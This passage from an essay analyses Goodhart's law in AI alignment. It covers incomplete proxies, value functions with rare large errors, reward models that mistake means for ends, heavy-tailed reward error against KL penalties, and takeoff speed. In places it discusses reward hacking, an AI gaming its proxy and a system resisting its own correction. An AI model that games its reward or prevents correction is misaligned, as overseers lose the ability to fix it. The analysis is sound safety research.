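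The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so the system maximises happiness alone. The table shows one route it could take, starting from (3, 3).

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Resources used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

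At first the system uses spare resources to increase happiness, and everyone benefits. Once they run out, it can only increase happiness by reducing beauty. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, the second adds 0.17 and the third only 0.08. A person who cared about both would have stopped before making any of these trades. The system makes all three because its objective gives beauty no weight, so even 0.08 units of happiness is an improvement.

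The example also helps defenders of the argument from Goodhart's law, who need to explain why a proxy should stop tracking the true objective under strong optimisation. Neth observes that the proof of Theorem 1 places no conditions on true utility. It therefore also covers a proxy that contains nothing people value in itself, and that they chose only because it usually goes along with something they do value. Test scores and education may rise together in an ordinary school, but if they compete for the same teaching hours, a system that maximises scores will take those hours away from everything else.

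### When an omission becomes arbitrarily costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to know when the final state is bad as well as lopsided. Their Theorem 2 gives a condition on the true utility and the resource constraint. For every number v, however low, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v}

must be compact. For sets of this kind, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, anyone who changes the world further and further in one direction must eventually either run out of resources or reach states worth less than v. The condition uses the cost function alone and ignores the lower bounds.

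According to Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if omitting any attribute can be made as harmful as you like by reducing that attribute's lower bound. More exactly, for any value v, any continuous and increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and any omitted attribute k, there is some level B such that, if the lower bound of k is below B, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to v or lower.

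The condition has this effect because it lets the robot achieve a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least v. Since the set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy score. If attribute k can go lower from that state, the robot can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. A robot that maximises the proxy must therefore end up at a state worth less than v.

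In Neth's example, happiness cannot rise above about 4.32, even if beauty uses no resources. If beauty could fall to −100, the system would let it fall that far to gain less than 0.1 in happiness, and the final state would be worth about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler assumptions that guarantee compactness. Each attribute must contribute separately to utility and to cost, and an extra unit must always cost at least some fixed amount. An attribute's sensitivity, the gain in utility per unit of resources, must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. So the person gains less from each further transfer as the robot puts more into the attributes in its proxy.

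Neth gives an example in which the condition fails. True utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Moving a unit from x to y always loses one point of true utility and gains two. The system drives x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 predicts, but this is also the best outcome for the person. Leaving x out of the proxy therefore does no harm, however low the bound on x.

### Two problems with the theorem

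Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that, under their conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. Neth argues that the theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, so it does not establish that this would happen in any particular world.

His two-feature world satisfies the compactness condition. Maximising happiness from a start at (3, 3), worth 6, leads to a corner worth 4.25, so people end up worse off. The system reaches the same corner from a start at (2, 2), but that start is worth only 4, so people end up slightly better off. Their losses are limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. If its lower bound were −1, the final state would be worth about 3.29, and people would also end up worse off from (2, 2).

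The theorem's practical force therefore depends on how bad things are when a neglected attribute reaches its minimum. Hedges and breathable air can both fall to zero, but most people could live without hedges and nobody would survive without air. A designer who leaves out either one has missed a single attribute, and in the theorem the two mistakes differ only in the value of the states they lead to.

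Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any true utility with a minimum value. Suppose the worst possible world scores 0. Then every state is worth at least 0, so with v = 0 the set in the theorem contains every state the cost function allows. Reducing an attribute never increases the cost, so that set has no lower bound and isn't compact.

This is awkward because there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy could still do harm in such a world. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks states in the same order as the old one, and the system still ends up in the corner, but the theorem no longer applies. He also argues that utilities without limits should be avoided anyway, because they cause trouble for theories of choice under uncertainty.

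### Balance

Neth suggests two replacement conditions. Both are about how valuable states look, and neither requires values to fall without limit.

The weaker condition, Minimal Balance, holds if every state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy reduces all the omitted attributes to their lower bounds, so it cannot lead to a best state. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources. Maximising the proxy gives the ideal bargain for some of them, and it would be surprising if the ideal bargain for everyone gave nothing to all the others.

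A system can miss the best state without causing a disaster. In the happiness and beauty example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the system starts, including at (2, 2), where maximising the proxy makes things better. So Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

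The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because it is worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The start at (2, 2) does not satisfy it, because it is worth 4 and some states without beauty are worth more. Neth gives the everyday example of a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department might gain from publishing many more papers, even if they were slightly less significant. But if its members flooded the journals with variations on a single paper, no number of publications would make up for the loss.

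These conditions also assume less about human values. Compactness can hold on one numerical scale and fail on another that ranks every state in the same order, as the function between 0 and 1 shows. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, so it makes sense even for someone who doubts that values have exact numerical sizes. Minimal Balance depends only on which states rank first.

Neither condition indicates the size of the loss. On Neth's scale from 0 to 1, the start at (3, 3) scores 0.998 and the final state 0.986. Actual Balance holds, and the proxy makes things worse, but the loss is only about one hundredth of the scale. Neth defines two kinds of "proxy loss" to measure the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 on the original scale. Actual proxy loss is the value of the present state minus the value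 of the state the proxy leads to, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2). Even a flawed proxy can be the sensible choice if the burden of measuring what it leaves out would outweigh the ideal proxy loss.

### The cost of one omission among many

In Neth's example the proxy leaves out half of what matters, which is not a small error. When the proxy leaves out less, the same arithmetic shows that the loss can be small. Suppose there are 100 attributes, true utility is their sum, and the sum of 2^s over all the attributes, where s is the amount of each, can be at most 1,000. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 332. If the proxy leaves out one attribute and the lower bounds are zero, the system ends with none of that attribute and slightly more of the other 99, for a total of 330, a loss of less than 1%.

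This also makes Actual Balance harder to satisfy. If people start with 3 of each attribute, worth 300 in total, the system that neglects one of the 100 attributes leaves them 30 points better off. With only two attributes, the equivalent start led to a loss. Neth says the condition is plausible when the omitted features contribute significantly to value. The fewer attributes a designer leaves out, the less safely we can assume that they do.

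Either of two changes to the example makes the single omission disastrous. The first is to let the omitted attribute fall as low as −1,000, which makes the final state worth about −670. The second is to make true utility the product of the 100 attributes instead of their sum. One attribute at zero then makes the whole future worthless, however well the other 99 do.

Yudkowsky's future without boredom is close to the second case, because he thinks even a wonderful experience loses most of its worth without novelty. Someone who thinks of values as a sum would see novelty as one missing item in a long list. The theorems are compatible with both views, so they can't be used to decide which is right. They show that the harm from a single omission depends less on how many attributes the proxy includes than on how the missing one affects the value of the rest.

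### What the model leaves out

The robot in the model knows exactly what its actions will do. Neth suggests adding uncertainty by treating each attribute as its expected value, or average over the possible outcomes. The theorems still hold, but true utility then depends only on these averages, so it cannot reflect, for example, a preference for a world in which two good things are unlikely to fail at the same time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider it unclear whether the catastrophes in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, would be easy to avoid. Their own model has an uncertain environment and a true reward between −1 and 1.

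The model also assumes that nothing but the robot changes its world. In reality, other people and events change it too, and a system with limited control might never reduce a neglected attribute to its minimum. Neth accepts that this could prevent the harm but thinks it unwise to count on it. He also notes that researchers disagree about whether AI systems are utility maximisers. Shah doubts that maximisation is a good model of how AI systems will behave by default, although he praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for making several ideas precise.

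The model covers only proxies that leave out some attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends it to proxies that depend on every attribute but still rank states wrongly. The proxy in the original model is also fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can do better by updating the proxy or by limiting the robot's effect on the attributes the proxy leaves out.

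*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to expect omissions to become more common. It adapts an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an agent divides its effort among several tasks. Under five assumptions, an AI agent puts too little effort into any quality that its evaluation does not cover. As developers give agents more tools, the number of qualities that matter grows with the number of possible tool combinations. Evaluation grows only in step with the number of tools, so it covers a shrinking share of those qualities. Too little effort is a milder result than the minimum in Theorem 1, and it does not by itself imply a catastrophe.

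Finally, the theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. True utility might fall from the first day, or rise for years and then fall. Neth thinks long-run results are still worth having, but he would like to know what happens in the short run, which would require stronger assumptions about how the system optimises. An early rise can make the error harder to catch. On the route from (3, 3) in the table, when the system begins to give up beauty, true utility is still higher than it was at the start, so a person who only checked whether things were better than before would see no reason to step in.

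## How close to right must an objective be?

A designer who leaves nothing out of an objective can still give some outcomes the wrong score. How dangerous this is depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Even extreme optimisation does little harm if every possible outcome has nearly the right score, but it can lead to the worst available outcome if most scores are exactly right and a few are badly wrong.

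### When every score is nearly right

Suppose that U, the system's objective, never differs by more than ε from V, the true utility. Let b be the best state by people's standards and c the state the system chooses. Then

V(c) ≥ U(c) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the two scores for any state differ by at most ε. The middle step holds because the system preferred c to b. So people lose at most 2ε compared with the best possible outcome. The loss comes close to this limit when the system scores the best state too low and the state it chooses too high, each by about ε. If ε is 0.1, the system might score a state worth 0.90 at 0.80 and a state worth 0.71 at 0.81. It would choose the second state, and people would lose 0.19.

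The bound holds however powerful the system is. A superintelligence that searched every possible future would leave people at most 2ε worse off than they could have been. The bound also covers choices under uncertainty, because if the scores never differ by more than ε, neither do their averages. So the claim that extreme optimisation for any slightly wrong objective ends badly is false in this sense of "slightly".

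But ε has to be small compared with how much V would fall in a catastrophe. Suppose V is 1 for the best future and 0 for human extinction. If ε is 0.01, the future is guaranteed to be worth at least 0.98. But if V depends almost entirely on what happens in distant galaxies, and human survival adds only 0.01, the same ε permits extinction.

### Why the guarantee is hard to obtain

The bound requires U to be nearly right at every state the system could bring about, including states nobody has imagined. Random testing cannot establish this. If testers check a million random states and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that U is wrong at fewer than three states in a million. But a world of just 100 on-off switches has about 1.3 × 10^30 states, so U could still be wrong at up to about 4 × 10^24 of them. If U scores even one of those far too high, a thorough search for the highest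 score may find it.

Testing works better when scores cannot change sharply between similar states, because each test then also limits how large the error can be in nearby states. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes the world, and neither U nor V changes faster than that number does. If ten evenly spaced tests find no error above 0.01, the error cannot exceed 0.11 anywhere. But if describing the world takes 100 such numbers, the same spacing requires 10^100 tests.

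### When most scores are right

Cross and colleagues study what can happen when people have a guarantee about most states but not all. In their model, researchers train an agent, confirm that its value function is close enough to the human one, and then let it optimise the world.

They define an optimiser as a rule that takes the initial probability of each state, a target function and an amount of optimising power, k, and gives new probabilities. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As k increases, the average score on the target never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states whose scores are arbitrarily close to the highest. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(kU), where U is the state's score, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

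Cross and colleagues call a function U "η-catastrophic" if maximising it eventually brings the average of V down to η or lower, for any initial probabilities and any optimiser. If η is the lowest value that V takes, they call U catastrophic. The word therefore refers to the worst outcome in the model, which could be anything from a minor inconvenience to human extinction.

Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching.

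| Outcome | Value to people (V) | Agent's score (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but its favourite is the crash. The effect of this error depends on optimising power. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three outcomes are equally likely. The Boltzmann optimiser then gives these results:

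| Optimising power (k) | Probability of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

A moderate amount of optimisation helps, because its main effect is to prevent unnecessary turns. With more power, the crash takes over.

The agent's error is rare but large. It gives the highest possible score to an outcome that should get the lowest, so ε is 1 and the 2ε bound guarantees nothing. If the agent had overrated the crash by less than 0.9, strong optimisation would have sent both trains straight on. Few people would call an objective that ranks a train crash first slightly wrong, but it could look that way on a test that only counts agreements, especially in a network of 20 switches, where the agent could be wrong about only one setting in a million.

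Cross and colleagues prove two general results about finite worlds where scores run from 0 to 1. Theorem 4.1 covers the case where people consider some states better than others but none perfect. In that case, a catastrophic function can pass the researchers' test if the test allows disagreement about even one state. One such function is V with the worst state's score changed to 1.

Theorem 4.2 gives a more encouraging result for cases where people give some states a perfect score of 1 and use at least three different scores in all. A catastrophic function must score every perfect state lower than people do, because otherwise an optimiser could choose one, and it must also score the worst state higher. If 200 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a catastrophic function must disagree with people about at least 201 states, so a test that allows disagreement about no more than 20% of states rules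 out every such function. People who would be completely happy with many different outcomes can therefore tolerate more error.

However, a function that isn't catastrophic by this definition may still be dangerous. For example, a function might assign 1 to the worst state as well as to all the perfect ones, so an agent optimising it would have no preference between them. The definition doesn't count this function as catastrophic because some optimisers would choose a perfect state, but others would choose the worst one.

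### A thin spike at the worst state

The result is worse in a continuous world, where each state is described by a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Cross and colleagues assume that U and V are continuous and that each ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers sample states at random and accept U if the probability that it differs from V by more than a tolerance α is less than β. According to Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic function can pass this test whatever V is and however small the researchers make α and β.

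The proof constructs U by copying V and adding a thin spike at a state where V is 0, so that U reaches 1 there. A few further adjustments make the tip of the spike the only state with the highest score, so strong optimisation leads to it. The spike can be made thin enough for U to pass the test.

Testers could deliberately look for serious failures instead of sampling at random, as a railway engineer would check for crashes first. Cross and colleagues consider a test that checks only the worst state. No fully catastrophic function can pass it, but some that pass lead to states almost as bad.

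These theorems show that some functions that pass the tests are catastrophic, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say this too. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

To calculate how likely a catastrophe is, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible function. One candidate for these probabilities is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that a short computer program can describe. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, and a spike at exactly the worst state seems to require extra code. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. One language might have a one-word command for the spiked function and need many pages to describe V. Cross and colleagues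 point out that the choice of language can make the probability of any function as high or as low as you like. We therefore can't use a simplicity prior to settle how likely a catastrophe is until someone shows which language resembles a real training process.

### The right values with the wrong weights

An objective can also include everything people care about but trade those things off wrongly, as in Yudkowsky's story of aliens who value novelty less than people do. Cross and colleagues model this by assuming that an increase in any attribute raises both the system's score and people's. The system will raise any attribute it can without lowering another, so it moves toward the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no such improvement is possible.

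Theorem 6.1 applies when the attributes are bounded. It implies that every state on the frontier maximises some function that assigns value to all the right things. An η-catastrophic function of this kind therefore exists exactly when the frontier includes a state worth η or less to people. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheap ingredients allow more meals, and at one end of the frontier the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody.

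The size of the loss depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose a and b are two attributes that cannot be negative and cannot add up to more than 10. People value a state at 2a + b, while the system scores it at a + 2b. People would choose 10 of a, worth 20 to them, but the system chooses 10 of b, worth 10 to them, so they lose half of the possible value. Now suppose people value a state at 1.01a + b and the system scores it at a + 1.01b. The system still chooses 10 of b where people would choose 10 of a, but they lose only 0.1 of a possible 10.1.

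So a tiny error in the weights can produce a completely different future that is almost as good. This follows from the 2ε bound, because the two scores in the second case never differ by more than 0.1. A system that gives some weight to everything people value could still be disastrous, but one with nearly correct weights is much safer, at least when value is a weighted sum and the amounts are limited.

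Even the worst set of weights usually leaves people with something. A system of this kind can reach the worst state only if that state is on the frontier and no other state is worse on any attribute without being better on another. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but unnatural.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The spiked function is dangerous, but nobody has explained why training would produce it. Stanford researchers have studied a different error, rewarding a means as if it were an end, which ordinary training does have a reason to produce. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate the distinction with chess. A player protects the queen only because this helps to win the game, so a correct reward function gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

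A small extra reward for a useful step seems harmless, because it encourages the system to do what a sensible person would do anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can be ruinous. Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. The system can try to leave, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability q.
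- The intermediate state has a reward of −1. From here the system can go straight to the goal, or stay as long as it likes.
- The goal has a large reward, M. The system then returns to the common state.

People want the highest average reward per step. Suppose q is 1/100 and M is 1,000. A system that always moves on spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two. It therefore earns 999 every 102 steps, or about 9.8 per step.

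Now suppose the proxy gives 10 for the intermediate state instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else. Under the proxy, a system that keeps moving earns 1,010 every 102 steps, or about 9.9 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 10 per step. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there and never reaches the goal again. Its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

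This result is consistent with the 2ε bound, which for an error of 11 allows a loss of up to 22 per step. The actual loss is about 10.8. The error is only about 1% of the reward for reaching the goal, but the system can reach the goal only once every 102 steps, so it can earn only 9.8 per step on average, which is less than the error.

Marklund and colleagues also define this kind of error more generally. In their definition, a proxy conflates means and ends if it is equivalent to a mixture of true reward and value. The value of a state is the reward, above the long-run average, that a system can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. In the example, the intermediate state has almost as much value as the goal because it leads straight there. With q at 1/100 and M at 1,000, a proxy that is 99% reward and 1% value still produces the right behaviour. If the share of value rises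 to 1.2%, the system stays in the intermediate state forever.

Their first theorem is that, for any minimum share of value, however small, the system fails in this way if M is large enough and q is small enough. But once M and q are fixed, a small enough share is harmless, so the theorem does not mean that every slight error of this kind is ruinous in every environment.

The error could easily arise in practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to choose between examples of a system's behaviour, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the system to score highly on that model. People naturally prefer an example that ends in a promising position. A common method of fitting the model assumes that people judge only what happened in the example, so it treats reaching a promising position as a reward in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that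 when each example is a single step and the data are unlimited, this method can learn the value function instead of the reward function. Their three-state system then fails completely for a wide range of M and q.

Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Agents trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward each time a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a short time. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by never moving on to the longer exercises that lead to a cure. Marklund and colleagues expect the provider to notice and fix this fault, but the system might then get stuck on another intermediate goal.

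In both cases, the system cannot often return to the states people want most, but it can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. Marklund and colleagues think these two features make such errors dangerous. Their theorem about small shares applies only to the three-state example, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. The system also fails by getting stuck, which is far from attacking humanity. Even so, their work is better evidence for the claim about small errors than the thin spike is, because it explains how a normal training process could produce the error.

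### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The remaining results concern errors that vary across outcomes in a way that statistics can describe. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) briefly describes them.

- Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall players who are not very good.
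- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. This is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply at the extremes.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the proxy does not change the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both longer and better. If a reward model learns to favour length, optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better.
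- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) puts it. That someone might be the AI system itself. The researchers behind the *Scaling Laws* paper thought their models were too weak to do this in 2022, but that later systems might not be.

The distinction matters because regressional Goodhart alone may be fairly harmless. Suppose the proxy score is the true utility plus a random error, with both drawn independently from the same normal distribution. On average, an output that scores 10 has a true utility of 5, and one that scores 20 has a true utility of 10. The score overstates the true utility, but choosing a higher-scoring output still helps on average.

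### When extreme errors are common

This reassurance depends on how often very large errors occur. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If that probability is 1/x³, for example, one error in 1,000 is greater than 10. With a standard normal distribution, which has a light tail, fewer than one error in 10^23 is that large.

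In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and consider only the outputs that score above some threshold. They assume that utility and error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than utility's, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to where it started, because the highest scores almost always come from outputs with an enormous error and ordinary utility. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

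In the first result, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", the system ends up no better than it was before optimisation. The theorem does not imply that it ends up worse, so this is not a catastrophe in any of the senses Bostrom or Yudkowsky had in mind.

Developers who use RLHF often try to limit the damage from errors with a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

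KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the trained model's probability distribution over outputs, and Q is the original model's. Training maximises the average reward minus a constant times this divergence, so a departure from the original behaviour is favoured only if it adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

The penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's error exceeds 1,000 in one out of a billion outputs, as the 1/x³ rule implies. A trained model that does this 1% of the time gains about 15 in average reward with a divergence of only about 0.15. If its errors instead exceed a million, it needs only one such output in 100,000 for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, a model can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence. True utility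 hardly changes, because the model behaves normally almost all the time.

With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes average utility grow without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of text sequences and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, though one set of results was ambiguous. Using the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. However, the models were small, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

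Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of utility in real reward models. In their example, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exactly right except when utility is between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero and have light tails, but almost all the highest proxy scores come from outputs of middling quality. However hard the system searches, it will tend to choose these over much better outputs. Experiments have found that true quality can fall under strong optimisation, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined seem to have light tails. They think some kind of dependence between error and utility explains this.

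They do not claim that catastrophic Goodhart is the normal result of RLHF. The policies in their proof are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may well find others. Capping the reward would prevent the problem, but it could introduce a different error. A system that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to distinguish very large gains or losses from moderate ones if its reward treated them the same.

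### When more optimisation does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The argument about small errors depends on the strong form, because optimisation that was merely useless would leave people no worse off than before.

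Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine what happens when a proxy's error depends on the goal. They first assume that the goal and the error are both normally distributed and that the goal varies more. In this case, which they call benign, optimising the proxy still improves the goal, although the correlation between the two fades among the highest scores.

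Their formula also shows why it matters that the goal varies more than the error. Suppose the goal has variance g, the error has variance e, and their covariance is c. For each extra unit of proxy score, the goal rises by about (g + c) / (g + e + 2c). If g is 1, e is 4 and c is −1.5, this comes to −0.25, so raising the proxy reduces the goal. Light tails don't prevent harm when errors are large and tend to overrate bad outcomes.

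In their second case, the goal averages 1 and cannot fall below zero, while the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is small. As the proxy score rises, the average goal falls towards zero, and in this example it falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the probability of an error above x shrinks roughly as 1/x², the goal averages about 1/10,000 when the proxy score is above 100. With a lighter tail that shrinks as 1/x³, it averages about 1/1,000,000. So knowing the tail of the error is not enough to predict the harm, because how the error depends on the goal can matter more.

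Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure how the error behaves at the extremes. They think the error is unlikely to have a light enough tail, because it can grow in any of the many respects the objective leaves unconstrained. They argue that since developers cannot tell in advance where optimisation will begin to do harm, developers should limit it on principle, for example by stopping training early or restricting model size.

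Their point about the turning point is persuasive, since results can improve for some time before they get worse, as in the railway example. Their claim about the default is weaker. Not knowing what form the error takes is not evidence that it takes the harmful one, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. They also need the premise of instrumental convergence to get from a worsening objective to a loss of human control. But a limit on optimisation could be worthwhile even if the harmful case is unlikely. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose among the better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

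## Why would fast growth in capability make a small error harder to correct?

Goodhart's law concerns how much a system optimises, not how quickly its power grows. People regularly find and fix faults in bridges, medicines and computer programs. If they could do the same with a slightly wrong objective, it would be an ordinary fault. The argument for catastrophe therefore depends on the premise that an AI system's power may grow faster than people can notice and correct an error.

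### The race between correction and influence

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), Katja Grace, who doubts that human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, described this premise as roughly a race between the correction of errors and the growth of AI influence. She considers AI systems that become a large part of the world without abruptly taking it over, while people can still modify them, give them different roles and build new ones. The outcome then depends on how strongly the errors push the world away from good futures and how strongly people can push back.

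Suppose people need six months to notice and repair an error in an AI system's objective. In that time, the influence of AI systems grows by 19% if it doubles every two years, but 64-fold if it doubles every month, even though the error is the same size in both cases.

Growth can also turn a harmless error into a harmful one. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, more optimising power helped at first and then made a crash almost certain. If the agent's power starts at 10 and doubles every year, inspectors who check it yearly will find a 2% chance of a crash after one year, 14% after two and 90% after three, so they get a clear warning at the second inspection. If the power doubles every month, the chance reaches 90% after three months, before the first inspection.

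### Bostrom's equation

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that it might not, because improvements may become harder to find or progress may depend on something the machines cannot speed up.

Bostrom's equation in *Superintelligence* allows for both possibilities:

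rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system, not the power with which the system pursues its objective. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires. At first, people supply most of the effort. After the point Bostrom calls the "crossover", the system supplies most of it.

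Suppose the system has passed this point and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes

dI/dt = cI

where c is a constant. This is exponential growth. If the first doubling takes a year, so does every later one, and the system is about 1,000 times as intelligence-rich by this measure after ten years.

Now suppose recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. The equation becomes

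dI/dt = cI²

If the first doubling again takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The tenth takes about 17 hours, and the formula reaches infinity after two years. A real system would run into physical limits, but it could improve enormously before it reached them.

The table shows how much the system would grow during a six-month repair in each case.

| When the fault appears | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
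|---|---|---|
| At the start | 41% | 33% |
| After 12 months | 41% | 100% |
| After 18 months | 41% | No limit in the formula |

In the second case, a repair team that kept up easily in the first year could not keep up by the middle of the second, even working as fast as before. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by the same amount each year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Good's argument gives a reason to expect more effort, but it doesn't show whether recalcitrance will rise or fall.

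Bostrom gave some reasons why AI systems might be easy to improve. Developers might be missing a single insight, so that progress is slow until they find it and then very fast. There might also be a large stock of computing hardware that a better program could use immediately.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

Bostrom calls the rise from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to try remedies, train experts and create new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people can respond but have little time to work out a new approach. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. It might be over before most people noticed, and the outcome would depend on preparations people had already made. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

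He also thought people would probably have only one chance to get the objective right. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't apply those lessons to a system that can prevent its own correction. So the first such system must already have an acceptable objective, and tests on weaker systems may not show whether it does.

A fast takeoff strengthens this claim, because the system could become impossible to correct before anyone had studied its earlier behaviour. But the claim also needs a separate reason to think that the system would resist correction. If a system improved in an afternoon and still let people change its objective, they would have as many chances to correct it as they liked. Even with a single chance, an objective that gave every possible outcome nearly the right score would be good enough.

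### Tools that improve other tools

Bostrom's equation assumes that the system improves largely by itself. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any small group of people or machines could do this. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about it in 2008.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those same tools, and keeps the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team didn't take over anything, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights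 are rarely enough, and that useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

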